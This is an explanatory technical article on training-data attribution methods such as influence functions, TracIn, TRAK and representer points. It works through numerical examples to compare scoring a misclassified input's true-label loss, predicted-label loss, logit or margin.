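# Explaining a model's prediction versus explaining its error in training-data attribution

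## What does training-data attribution measure, and why does a wrong prediction force a choice?

Training-data attribution is a family of methods that score each training example for its effect on some piece of a trained machine-learning model's behaviour, such as one classification. Practitioners use the scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and choose better training sets. The mathematics comes largely from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, when Dennis Cook and others worked out how far a single data point could move a fitted linear model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

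An attribution score has to be about a number. "The model took this cat for a dog" is not a number, so whoever runs the method must first pick one to represent it, such as the raw score of the dog class or some measure of how wrong the model was about the cat. That number is called the target, and the input under study is called the query. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls the target the "measurement function", and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "model output function". *TRAK* describes the model's loss on the query as a natural choice of target, but adds that the appropriate choice depends on the setting. The choice is hard to avoid when the model misclassifies the query, because the predicted label and the correct label each have their own loss.

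### Logits, probabilities and loss

A classifier computes one raw score, a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. With $s_c$ for the logit of class $c$,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction.

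Take a photo of a cat and a classifier with three classes. The logits are 1.79 for dog, 1.10 for cat and 0 for horse. Exponentiating them gives 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are dog 0.6, cat 0.3 and horse 0.1. The model predicts dog, and it is wrong. (Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities as they are; only the differences between logits matter.)

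Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{label}}$$

The loss is zero when the model gives the label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the average loss over the training set.

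During training, the loss formula uses the label attached to each example. For a query, we have to choose the label. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, state that a test input's label can be any label, not only the true one. With the label "cat", the photo's loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, which is the true-label loss. With "dog", it is −log 0.6, or 0.51, which is the predicted-label loss. Both losses are legitimate targets for attribution, and so is the dog logit.

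### What a score estimates

Koh and Liang ask how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. An attribution score estimates that change for one target, or the change if the example counted slightly less. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) puts both versions into one definition. Each training example has a weight that multiplies its loss during training, with 1 for ordinary inclusion and 0 for removal. Training with a given set of weights produces a model, and that model gives a value of the target. Attribution tries to predict that value from the weights without retraining.

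One could measure each training example's influence by deleting it, retraining the model, and seeing how far the target moves. Koh and Liang's experiments on handwritten digits used 55,000 training images, so this would take 55,000 retrainings even for a small model. Researchers are therefore interested in formulas that need only the trained model or a few saved copies of it.

### The influence-function score

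Influence functions work out what a small change of weight would do to the end point of training. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $z_i$ for a training example together with its label, $L(z_i,\theta)$ for its loss and $n$ for the size of the training set. Suppose that training has reached the exact minimum of the average loss. At a minimum the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, is zero. Now give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. Its own gradient no longer cancels against the rest, and the minimum shifts until the slopes balance again. How far it shifts depends on how steeply the average loss curves upward around the old minimum. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, records that curvature. To first order the parameters move by

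$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

where $\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$ is the gradient of the training example's loss. Removing the example is the case $\epsilon = -1/n$, which cancels its share of the average. The last step is the chain rule. If $f$ is the target, its change is the dot product of its own gradient with the parameter shift, so taking $z_i$ out changes $f$ by about $\frac{1}{n}$ times

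$$S(z_i) = \nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

This is the influence-function score for a target that is a loss. The query gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ contains the slope of the target with respect to each parameter, and $\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$ contains the corresponding slopes for the training example's loss. The inverse Hessian between them gives extra weight to directions in which the average training loss is nearly flat, because the other examples barely constrain the parameters there.

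Real neural networks break these assumptions because their loss has many minima, training usually stops short of any of them, and $H$ may have no inverse. Researchers usually replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian plus a small constant on the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the score then approximates the effect of changing one example's weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to where training left them, which is a more local change than retraining. How well the scores match actual retraining varies by method and by target.

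### The TracIn score

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, propose another method, TracIn, which tracks the query's loss during training. In the ideal version, each training step uses one example, and the score of $z_i$ is the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that use $z_i$. The scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the drop in the query's loss from the start of training to the end.

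The ideal version would need the query in hand before training began, and a record of every step. Two approximations remove the need. A step of gradient descent on $z_i$ moves the parameters by minus the step size times the gradient of $z_i$'s loss, so for a small step the query's loss falls by about the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. And a few saved copies of the model, known as checkpoints, can stand in for the full history. With $\theta_k$ for the parameters at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ for the step size around that time,

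$$\text{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla f(\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z_i,\theta_k)$$

Each term in TracIn's sum is positive when a step that lowers the training example's loss would also lower the query's loss. TracIn doesn't require inverting a Hessian. It also doesn't involve deleting the example, so it fits the counterfactual definition only loosely. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, at least for data with near copies, because deleting one of two near-identical photos may change nothing even though the pair together shaped the prediction. However, the formula assumes a simple form of training. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists the optimizer, batch composition and learning-rate schedule among the points where such formulas can differ from the real procedure.

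### Only the query side changes

Both scores multiply a gradient from the query by a gradient from the training example, and the target $f$ affects only the query's gradient. The training example's gradient always comes from its own training loss, under the label it had in training. A dog photo labeled "dog" contributes the gradient of −log p(dog) on that photo, whether the target is the cat photo's loss on "cat", its loss on "dog" or its dog logit. Choosing the predicted-label loss therefore relabels only the query. The training example keeps its label because $\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$ describes how the example acted on the parameters during training, which doesn't depend on the query.

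An influence function multiplies the query gradient by the inverse Hessian once per query, which is the computationally heavy step, and then compares the result with every training gradient. Explaining a second target for the same photo requires repeating that multiplication with a new query gradient, though the training gradients stay the same. TracIn needs only one more query gradient per checkpoint.

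### Which sign means what

Here, a training example with a positive score is always a proponent, meaning that it lowers the loss or raises the class score used as the target. An example with a negative score is an opponent and does the opposite. The two formulas above follow this convention when $f$ is a loss. When $f$ is a class score, such as the dog logit, both need a minus sign in front because a proponent then raises $f$.

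Published formulas vary. Koh and Liang define influence as the change in the query's loss when a training example gains weight, which gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

with $f$ the query's loss. A positive value in their original formula therefore marks an example that makes the loss worse, the opposite of the convention here, and they plot the negated value when they want to show helpful images. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, build the negation into the definition, so that positive means helpful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keep the original sign, with positive for harmful. Park and colleagues print the score without the minus sign for any model output whatever. Read literally, that makes a positive score the mark of a proponent if the output is a loss and of an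 opponent if it is a logit.

Even when the signs are correct, terms like "proponent" can mislead if it is unclear whether a method explains a class score or a loss. Pruthi and colleagues make this point about the representer-point method, an earlier technique that explains class scores and cannot easily explain losses. Its "excitatory" examples correspond to TracIn's proponents when the model classified the query correctly, and to TracIn's opponents when it did not. Hammoudeh and Lowd treat "excitatory" and "proponent" as synonyms.

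### Two questions about one photo

Why the model predicted dog for the cat photo and why it failed to predict cat are nearly the same question in everyday speech, but they have different attribution targets. The target is the predicted-label loss (or the dog logit) for the prediction and the true-label loss for the failure.

If the model had given cat 0.6 and dog 0.3, the predicted label and the correct label would both be "cat". The predicted-label loss and the true-label loss would then be the same function of the parameters, and every training example would get the same score under both. The model actually gave dog 0.6 and cat 0.3, so the predicted-label loss is 0.51 and the true-label loss is 1.20. If retraining without a certain dog photo gave dog 0.58, cat 0.32 and horse 0.10, the predicted-label loss would rise to 0.54, making the photo a proponent of the dog prediction. The true-label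 loss would fall to 1.14, making the same photo an opponent of the correct answer. A photo can also be a proponent under both targets. For example, if leaving out some horse photo gave dog 0.59, cat 0.29 and horse 0.12, both losses would rise.

Researchers have taken both approaches to misclassified inputs. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) wanted to know why a text classifier made a given prediction, so they computed the loss on the predicted label instead of the true one. Their opening example is a sentence whose sentiment the model got wrong, and the top-scoring training examples are meant to suggest why it chose the wrong label.

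Koh and Liang wanted to find the source of an error. They took records of 20,000 diabetic patients and removed 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted to hospital. A model trained on the remaining records to predict readmission misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these children, they measured how much each training record influenced the loss on the true label. The four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The child who had not been readmitted was a strong proponent of the correct answer, and the three who had been were strong opponents.

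## What exactly does each target measure, and how are they related?

Every target for the cat photo is a function of the same three logits. The parameters can change the loss on "cat", the dog probability or any other target only by moving the logits, so the chain rule splits the query gradient into a part that depends on the target and a part that doesn't:

$$\nabla f(\theta) = \sum_c \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_c}\,\nabla s_c(\theta)$$

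The vector $\nabla s_c(\theta)$ holds the slope of class $c$'s logit with respect to each parameter. It depends on the photo and the model but not on the target. The target affects its own parameter gradient only through the slopes $\partial f/\partial s_c$, one for each class, which together form its gradient with respect to the logits, or logit gradient. Even if the network has a billion parameters, the parameter gradients of two targets for this photo can differ only because of these three numbers.

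Influence functions, and TracIn at a single checkpoint, multiply the query gradient by something that is the same for every target. For a given query, their scores are therefore linear in the target's gradient with respect to the logits. If one target's logit gradient is twice another's, every training example's score doubles. If it is the difference between two others, each score is the difference between the two corresponding scores. So targets can be compared through their logit gradients, which have only one entry per logit.

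### The logit gradients

Putting the softmax formula into the loss on label $k$ gives

$$L_k = -s_k + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The first term has slope −1 with respect to $s_k$ and slope 0 with respect to the other logits. The slope of the second term with respect to $s_c$ is $e^{s_c}$ divided by the total, which is just $p_c$. Adding the two,

$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial s} = p - e_k$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities and $e_k$ is the vector with 1 at class $k$ and 0 elsewhere. This difference is the residual. For the cat photo, with the classes in the order dog, cat, horse, the true-label loss has the logit gradient (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) − (0, 1, 0) = (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). Raising the dog logit by 0.01 would raise the loss on "cat" by about 0.006, and raising the cat logit by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.007.

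The probability $p_k$ equals $e^{-L_k}$, so its gradient is $-p_k$ times that of the loss, or $p_k(e_k - p)$. The log-odds, $\log p_k - \log(1-p_k)$, have derivative $1/(p_k(1-p_k))$ with respect to $p_k$, so their gradient is $(e_k - p)/(1-p_k)$. The gradient of logit $k$ is $e_k$, and the gradient of logit $k$ minus logit $j$ is $e_k - e_j$.

| Target | Value for the cat photo | Logit gradient | Slopes for dog, cat, horse |
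|---|---|---|---|
| True-label loss | 1.20 | $p - e_{\text{cat}}$ | 0.6, −0.7, 0.1 |
| Predicted-label loss | 0.51 | $p - e_{\text{dog}}$ | −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Dog logit | 1.79 | $e_{\text{dog}}$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog probability | 0.60 | $p_{\text{dog}}(e_{\text{dog}} - p)$ | 0.24, −0.18, −0.06 |
| Dog log-odds | 0.41 | $(e_{\text{dog}} - p)/(1 - p_{\text{dog}})$ | 1, −0.75, −0.25 |
| Predicted-versus-true margin | 0.69 | $e_{\text{dog}} - e_{\text{cat}}$ | 1, −1, 0 |

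The log-odds and the margin both measure dog's lead, but over different classes. The dog log-odds equal the dog logit minus the logarithm of $e^{s_{\text{cat}}} + e^{s_{\text{horse}}}$, so they compare dog with cat and horse combined, weighting each of those two classes by its probability. The margin compares dog with cat alone, so the horse logit doesn't affect it.

### Loss, probability and log-odds of the same class

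The logit gradients of the predicted-label loss, the dog probability and the dog log-odds are −1, 0.6 and 2.5 times $e_{\text{dog}} - p$, respectively. Any smooth function of $p_{\text{dog}}$ also has a logit gradient that is a multiple of $e_{\text{dog}} - p$, because its gradient is the function's slope times the gradient of $p_{\text{dog}}$.

The scores are linear in the logit gradient, so all three targets rank the training examples identically once signs are chosen to make proponents positive. A training photo that scores 0.20 for the predicted-label loss scores 0.12 for the dog probability and 0.50 for the dog log-odds. The targets still agree on the ranking after multiplication by an inverse Hessian or the random projection that Park and colleagues use to shorten the gradients in TRAK, because both operations are linear. Some methods also remove the difference in scale. Wei, Padhi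 and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, test a score that uses the cosine of the angle between the query gradient and the training gradient instead of their dot product. Dividing by the length of the query gradient removes the scale factor that differs between targets, so the loss, probability and log-odds get the same scores up to sign.

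The agreement also holds under actual retraining, if each deletion produces one retrained model. The deletion that lowers the dog probability most also raises the loss on "dog" most and lowers the log-odds most, because the loss always falls and the log-odds always rise as the probability rises.

It would be a mistake to drop the multiple everywhere, however. Park and colleagues write the cross-entropy loss as a function of the log-odds $f$ of the label's class:

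$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-f}\right)$$

The loss has slope $-(1-p)$ as a function of the log-odds, where $p$ is the probability of the label, so a training example's loss gradient is $-(1-p_i)$ times its log-odds gradient. The query's factor is the same in every score, but the training factor differs between examples and so changes the ranking. For example, $1-p_i$ is 0.01 for a dog photo that the model labels correctly with probability 0.99, and 0.8 for one with probability 0.2. TRAK therefore uses log-odds gradients for both the query and the training examples, then multiplies each training example's score by $1-p_i$.

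TRAK uses the log-odds of the correct class for both training and test inputs. If run as published on the cat photo, it would attribute the log-odds of "cat", and with a single model it would give the same ranking as the true-label loss. To explain the dog prediction, someone would have to supply "dog" as the photo's label.

### Where the agreement stops

The result applies to one query and one model, because the multiple depends on the query's probabilities. Suppose TracIn sums over two checkpoints, and the model gave dog a probability of 0.2 at the first and 0.6 at the second. Photo A contributes 3 and then 1 to the predicted-label loss score, a total of 4. Photo B contributes 1 and then 2.5, a total of 3.5, so A ranks above B. Switching to the log-odds multiplies the contributions by 1.25 at the first checkpoint and 2.5 at the second. A now totals 6.25 and B totals 7.5. The order reverses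 because the log-odds score gives more weight to the second checkpoint, where the model gave dog a higher probability.

The same thing happens when TRAK averages over several trained models, since each has its own probability for the query, and when someone adds up scores across many queries to explain a group of errors. TRAK's last step can also give the targets different results, because it shrinks every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. A threshold chosen for the log-odds would therefore remove a different set of examples if applied to the scores for the probability.

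A language model's answer counts as many queries here, because the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each prediction is a classification over the whole vocabulary. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) adapts TRAK to language models by averaging the target over all these classifications. For each token, the log-odds gradient is a multiple of the loss gradient, but the multiple depends on the token's probability, so the gradients of the averaged log-odds and the averaged loss are no longer parallel.

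Two targets can rank the training examples identically and both be wrong. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines influence as the change in the model's output, rather than in its loss, when an example is missing from training. It proves, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples, that TRAK's approximations can scramble the exact order of the examples while still separating strong influences from weak ones. Choosing the probability instead of the log-odds as the target would not correct the order.

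### The raw logit is different

The dog logit's gradient, (1, 0, 0), is not a multiple of (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.78, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean perpendicular.

Part of the gap comes from changes to the logits that don't affect the prediction. Adding 1 to all three logits raises the dog logit by 1 but leaves every probability unchanged. In every row of the table except the dog logit's, the slopes add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the target. A training example that raises all the logits equally is therefore a proponent of the dog logit, even though it doesn't make the model more likely to predict dog.

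Subtracting the average slope from each entry removes the shared part and leaves (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the log-odds gradient. The remaining gap arises because the centred logit gives cat and horse equal weight, while the log-odds give cat three times the weight of horse because the model gives cat three times the probability.

In one common shortcut, the shared part cancels by itself. Many practitioners compute TracIn only on the last layer, the matrix that multiplies a vector of features $h$ to produce the logits. The gradient of any target with respect to that matrix is the logit gradient times the feature vector, as Pruthi and colleagues use to save computation. At one checkpoint, leaving out the step size, the score for a loss becomes

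$$\left(g_q \cdot g_i\right)\left(h_q \cdot h_i\right)$$

where $g_q$ and $g_i$ are the logit gradients of the query's target and of the training example's loss. The entries of $g_i$ always add up to zero, so adding a constant to every entry of $g_q$ has no effect on the product. In earlier layers, where one parameter can feed into all the logits, the shared part can survive.

In a binary classifier with a single output, the logit is the log-odds of the positive class, and Park and colleagues use it as the target in that case. The logit and the log-odds differ when the model has a separate output for each class.

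### The margin is a difference between two losses

The loss on "cat" and the loss on "dog" both contain the logarithm of the total, $\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Subtracting one from the other cancels it:

$$L_{\text{cat}} - L_{\text{dog}} = s_{\text{dog}} - s_{\text{cat}}$$

The margin equals the true-label loss minus the predicted-label loss; for the photo, 1.20 − 0.51 and 1.79 − 1.10 both give 0.69. This equality holds for every value of the parameters, so it holds for the gradients too. Proponents raise the margin but lower a loss, so a training example's score for the margin is its score for the predicted-label loss minus its score for the true-label loss. Unlike the rankings above, this relation still holds when scores are summed over checkpoints, models and queries, because it involves no factor that depends on the probabilities.

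Removing the dog photo from the earlier example raised the loss on "dog" by 0.034 and lowered the loss on "cat" by 0.065. The margin therefore fell by 0.098 (the changes sum to 0.099 because of rounding), so the photo is a stronger proponent of the margin than of the dog prediction. Removing the horse photo, the proponent of both labels, raised the loss on "dog" by 0.017 and the loss on "cat" by 0.034. These effects partly cancel in the margin, which makes the photo a weak opponent of it.

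"Margin" has another meaning in this literature. Park and colleagues call the log-odds of the correct class a margin function in their algorithm, and Wang and colleagues, citing TRAK, use a "correct-class margin" as the target in their classification experiments. That quantity compares the correct class with all the others combined. For the cat photo it is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, while the predicted-versus-true margin with its sign reversed is −0.69.

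### Two classes: one list read from either end

If we multiply each class's loss gradient by that class's probability and add up the results, we get zero:

$$\sum_k p_k\,(p - e_k) = p\sum_k p_k - \sum_k p_k e_k = p - p = 0$$

This is because probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The gradient of $p_k$ is $-p_k$ times the gradient of the loss on $k$, so the loss gradients weighted by $p_k$ also add up to zero. In the running case, the weighted gradients are (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06) for dog, (0.18, −0.21, 0.03) for cat and (0.06, 0.03, −0.09) for horse, and each column adds up to zero.

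With only two classes, the sum has two terms, and one must be the exact opposite of the other:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cat}} = -\frac{p_{\text{dog}}}{p_{\text{cat}}}\,\nabla L_{\text{dog}}$$

Suppose the classifier had no horse class and kept the other two logits. The probabilities would be 2/3 for dog and 1/3 for cat, and every training example's score for the true-label loss would be −2 times its score for the predicted-label loss. The two scores would rank the training examples in opposite orders, so the strongest proponent of "dog" would be the strongest opponent of "cat", and one calculation would explain both the prediction and the error. With two classes, the true-label scores are always larger in magnitude for a misclassified query, because the predicted class has the higher probability.

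Because Koh and Liang's hospital readmission model had only two outcomes, attributing the predicted-label loss would have turned the three readmitted children from strong opponents of the correct answer into equally high-ranked proponents of the wrong one. We therefore can't use their finding to decide which of the two losses is better for finding the source of an error.

The reversal is exact for a single model. Over several checkpoints or models, the ratio $p_{\text{dog}}/p_{\text{cat}}$ varies, so the lists may not be exact reverses of each other, even with two classes.

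### More than two classes: an approximate reversal

A third class breaks the mirror. Solving the weighted sum for the true-label gradient in the running case gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{cat}} = -2\,\nabla L_{\text{dog}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\nabla L_{\text{horse}}$$

The first term is the reversed list, and the second adds the training example's effect on the loss on "horse". The coefficient 1/3 is the ratio of horse's probability to cat's, so the reversal is nearly exact when the model assigns the other classes much lower probability than the correct one.

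The logit gradients of the two losses are (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Their dot product is −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.01 = −0.44, and their lengths are $\sqrt{0.86}$ and $\sqrt{0.26}$, whose product is about 0.473. The cosine is therefore −0.44 / 0.473 ≈ −0.93, close to the −1 of gradients that point in exactly opposite directions.

A training example can still be a proponent of both "dog" and "cat". If its score is $a$ for the loss on "dog" and $b$ for the loss on "horse", its score for the loss on "cat" is $-2a - b/3$. When $a$ is positive, this score is positive only if $b$ is below $-6a$, so the example must oppose "horse" more than six times as strongly as it supports "dog". The horse photo with the unusual effect on both losses meets this condition, because removing it lowered the loss on "horse" by about eleven times as much as it raised the loss on "dog".

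The cosine depends on how the model spreads its probability. For any predicted class $a$ and correct class $b$, the dot product of the two loss gradients is

$$\|p\|^2 - p_a - p_b$$

where $\|p\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum can't exceed the largest probability, $p_a$, so the dot product is never above $-p_b$. In logit space, then, the two losses always pull in opposing directions to some extent when the prediction is wrong. The extent can be tiny. If a four-class model gave dog 0.34, fox 0.33, wolf 0.32 and cat 0.01, the cosine between the loss on "dog" and the loss on "cat" would be only −0.03. Lowering the loss on "dog" then mostly means taking probability from fox and wolf, whereas lowering the loss on "cat" means taking it from all three other animals. The two rankings could have almost nothing to do with each other.

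The figure of −0.93 is also specific to logit space. If one vector is an exact multiple of another, multiplying both by the same matrix preserves the relation, which is why the two-class result holds for any network. An angle that is only close to 180 degrees can change, because the slopes $\nabla s_c(\theta)$ and the inverse Hessian can stretch some directions and shrink others. The angle between the gradients in parameter space may therefore be closer to or further from 180 degrees than the angle between the logit gradients. Restricting TracIn to the last layer preserves the angle, because both query gradients share the same feature vector. Even there, the cosine describes only the query gradients, and how far the two lists differ also depends on the residuals of the training examples.

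### Regression: the error multiplies the prediction's scores

A regression model predicts a number instead of a class, which makes the relation between explaining the prediction and explaining the error especially simple. Wei and colleagues use the squared-error loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$$

with $f$ the prediction and $y$ the true value. Its slope with respect to the prediction is $f - y$, so by the chain rule

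$$\nabla L = (f - y)\,\nabla f$$

The loss gradient is the prediction's gradient times the error. If a model values a house at 320,000 dollars and the house sells for 300,000, the loss gradient is 20 times the prediction's gradient, working in thousands. Training examples that pushed the valuation up are proponents of the prediction but opponents with respect to the loss, so ranking examples by their effect on the loss reverses the ranking for the prediction. If the model had valued the house at 280,000 instead, pushing the valuation up would have lowered the loss, and the two rankings would be the same. Either way, attributing the error adds no information beyond the prediction's scores and the sign of the error.

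When the prediction is exactly right, the loss gradient is zero and so is every first-order score for the loss, but the prediction still depends on the training data. Suppose the model values the house correctly at 300,000, leaving out one sale would move the valuation to 303,000, and leaving out another would move it to 297,000. The two sales' scores for the prediction have opposite signs, because the first held the valuation down and the second held it up. Leaving out either sale and retraining would raise the loss by 4.5. The first-order loss score is still zero for both, because the loss grows with the square of the change in the prediction and so has zero slope where that change is zero.

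Wang and colleagues use the absolute error as their target for regression. Its gradient is the prediction's gradient times +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the error, so the scores don't shrink as the error does, and they are undefined when it is zero. By contrast, a classifier's cross-entropy loss flattens as the model grows confident in the label, although it never becomes exactly flat.

A training example's error weights its influence, just as $1-p_i$ does in TRAK. If the model predicts a training house's price exactly, the loss gradient for that house is zero, so the house has no first-order influence on any query for either target.

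### Representer points explain a logit

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed the representer-point method, which breaks the actual value of a class's logit into a sum with one term per training example, whereas influence functions and TracIn estimate changes.

The derivation needs only the last layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the features $h$ into logits, $s = Wh$. Training adds a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$, which grows with the squared size of the weights, to the average loss. At a point where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero,

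$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}\,h_i^{\top} + 2\lambda W = 0$$

where $\partial L_i/\partial s_i$ is the logit gradient of training example $i$'s own loss. Solving for $W$ shows that the last layer is a weighted sum of the training examples' features:

$$W = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_i}$$

Multiplying by the query's features gives its logits, and for class $k$ this is

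$$s_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\,(h_i \cdot h_q)$$

Each term is a representer value, the product of a weight for the training example and the similarity between its features and the query's. With cross-entropy loss, the weight is $(e_{y_i} - p_i)/(2\lambda n)$, where $y_i$ is the training label and $p_i$ is now the vector of probabilities that the model gives example $i$. The weight's entry for the example's own label is positive, and its other entries are negative. A dog photo with features like the query's therefore adds to the query's dog logit and subtracts from its cat and horse logits. Yeh and colleagues call a training example with a positive term excitatory and one with a negative term inhibitory.

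The derivative in $\alpha_i$ is taken at the training point. The appendix of Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn paper puts it at the test point, which appears to be a misprint. The zero-gradient condition involves only training losses, so the proof cannot produce a derivative of the test point's loss. Read literally, the appendix formula would also give all the training examples the same weight and rank them by feature similarity alone. And it would make the scores depend on the test point's label, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the method explains the prediction and not the loss.

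The query's loss doesn't break up in this way because it contains $\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not a sum over training examples. The margin, though, is a difference between two logits, so it does. The term for each training example is

$$(\alpha_{i,\text{dog}} - \alpha_{i,\text{cat}})\,(h_i \cdot h_q)$$

The margin equals the true-label loss minus the predicted-label loss, so representer points can divide this difference exactly among the training examples, though they can't divide either loss alone. Dividing the difference is probably the most natural way to use them on a misclassified input.

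Pruthi and colleagues remark that excitatory examples correspond to opponents when the query is misclassified. The decomposition shows that this always holds with two classes but is only a rule of thumb with three. With two classes, the entries of each $\alpha_i$ are equal and opposite, so a training example that raises the dog logit lowers the cat logit by the same amount, and the loss on "cat" must rise. With three, an example can raise both logits, so the loss on "cat" need not rise. A photo labeled "horse" raises both if its features have a negative dot product with the query's, because its weights for dog and cat are both negative.

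Representer points require a gradient of exactly zero, which ordinary training rarely reaches. For an already trained network, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with the penalty so that its outputs match the original network's. The original network's probabilities then replace the label in $\alpha_i$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the refitted outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. The method still explains the refitted model, and a close match in outputs doesn't guarantee that the two models depend on their training data in the same way.

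They also applied the method to errors. Their animal classifier got 15 of 181 test images of antelopes wrong, labeling 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the top inhibitory examples for all 12. These four images showed antelopes but were labeled as other animals, such as zebra or elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from these labels to suppress the antelope class when small antelopes appeared beside larger objects, and they suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image. Because the target is the antelope logit, this explains why the correct class scored low, but not why deer scored highest. They also don't report retraining without the four images to check whether the errors would go away.

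## Which training examples does each target bring up for one misclassified input?

The angle between two query gradients shows roughly how much two lists of training examples will differ, but the lists also depend on the training examples themselves. Five training examples are enough to show where the lists for the cat photo agree and differ. The calculation uses the last-layer TracIn score from the previous section, with a single checkpoint and a step size of 1. If all five examples have a feature similarity of 1 with the photo, the score is $g_q \cdot g_i$, the dot product of the gradient of the query's target with respect to the logits and the training example's residual.

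| Training example | Label | Probabilities (dog, cat, horse) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary dog | dog | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.2, 0.15, 0.05 |
| B, an ordinary cat | cat | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 |
| C, an ordinary horse | horse | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2 |
| D, a mislabelled cat | dog | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.7, 0.6, 0.1 |
| E, a dog-like horse | horse | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 |

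D is a cat mislabeled "dog", and the model still gives it a higher probability for cat. E has the right label, and the model classifies it correctly by a small margin.

### The scores

The loss on "cat" has the logit gradient (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) for the query. Multiplying this entry by entry with D's residual and adding up gives

$$(0.6)(-0.7) + (-0.7)(0.6) + (0.1)(0.1) = -0.83$$

For the loss on "dog", whose gradient is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), the same residual gives

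$$(-0.4)(-0.7) + (0.3)(0.6) + (0.1)(0.1) = 0.47$$

The dog logit and the margin need a minus sign in front because a proponent raises them. Their gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0), so D scores 0.7 for the dog logit and 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 for the margin. The other examples work the same way.

| Training example | True-label loss | Predicted-label loss | Dog logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
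| A, an ordinary dog | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| B, an ordinary cat | 0.34 | −0.16 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| C, an ordinary horse | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.1 | 0 |
| D, a mislabelled cat | −0.83 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| E, a dog-like horse | 0.12 | −0.18 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

In every row, the margin score is the predicted-label score minus the true-label score.

If the model takes a training step of size 1 on an example and only the last layer changes, the photo's logits change by minus that example's residual. A step on D raises the photo's dog logit by 0.7, lowers its cat logit by 0.6 and lowers its horse logit by 0.1. The dog-logit score and the margin score match the changes from this step exactly. The loss scores are linear estimates, and they are noticeably off at this step size. The loss on "cat" would rise by 0.98 instead of the estimated 0.83, and the loss on "dog" would fall by 0.32 instead of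 0.47. With a step a tenth as long, the loss on "cat" would rise by 0.085, against an estimate of 0.083.

### The mislabelled cat has the largest score under every target

D has by far the largest score in magnitude in each column, negative for the true-label loss and positive for the other targets. The same residual makes it the strongest opponent of "cat" and the strongest proponent of "dog". D's label, "dog", disagrees with the model's prediction for it, so a training step on D moves the model strongly toward "dog" and away from "cat". A, the ordinary dog, has the same effect at about a quarter of the strength, because the model already classifies it as a dog and little error remains.

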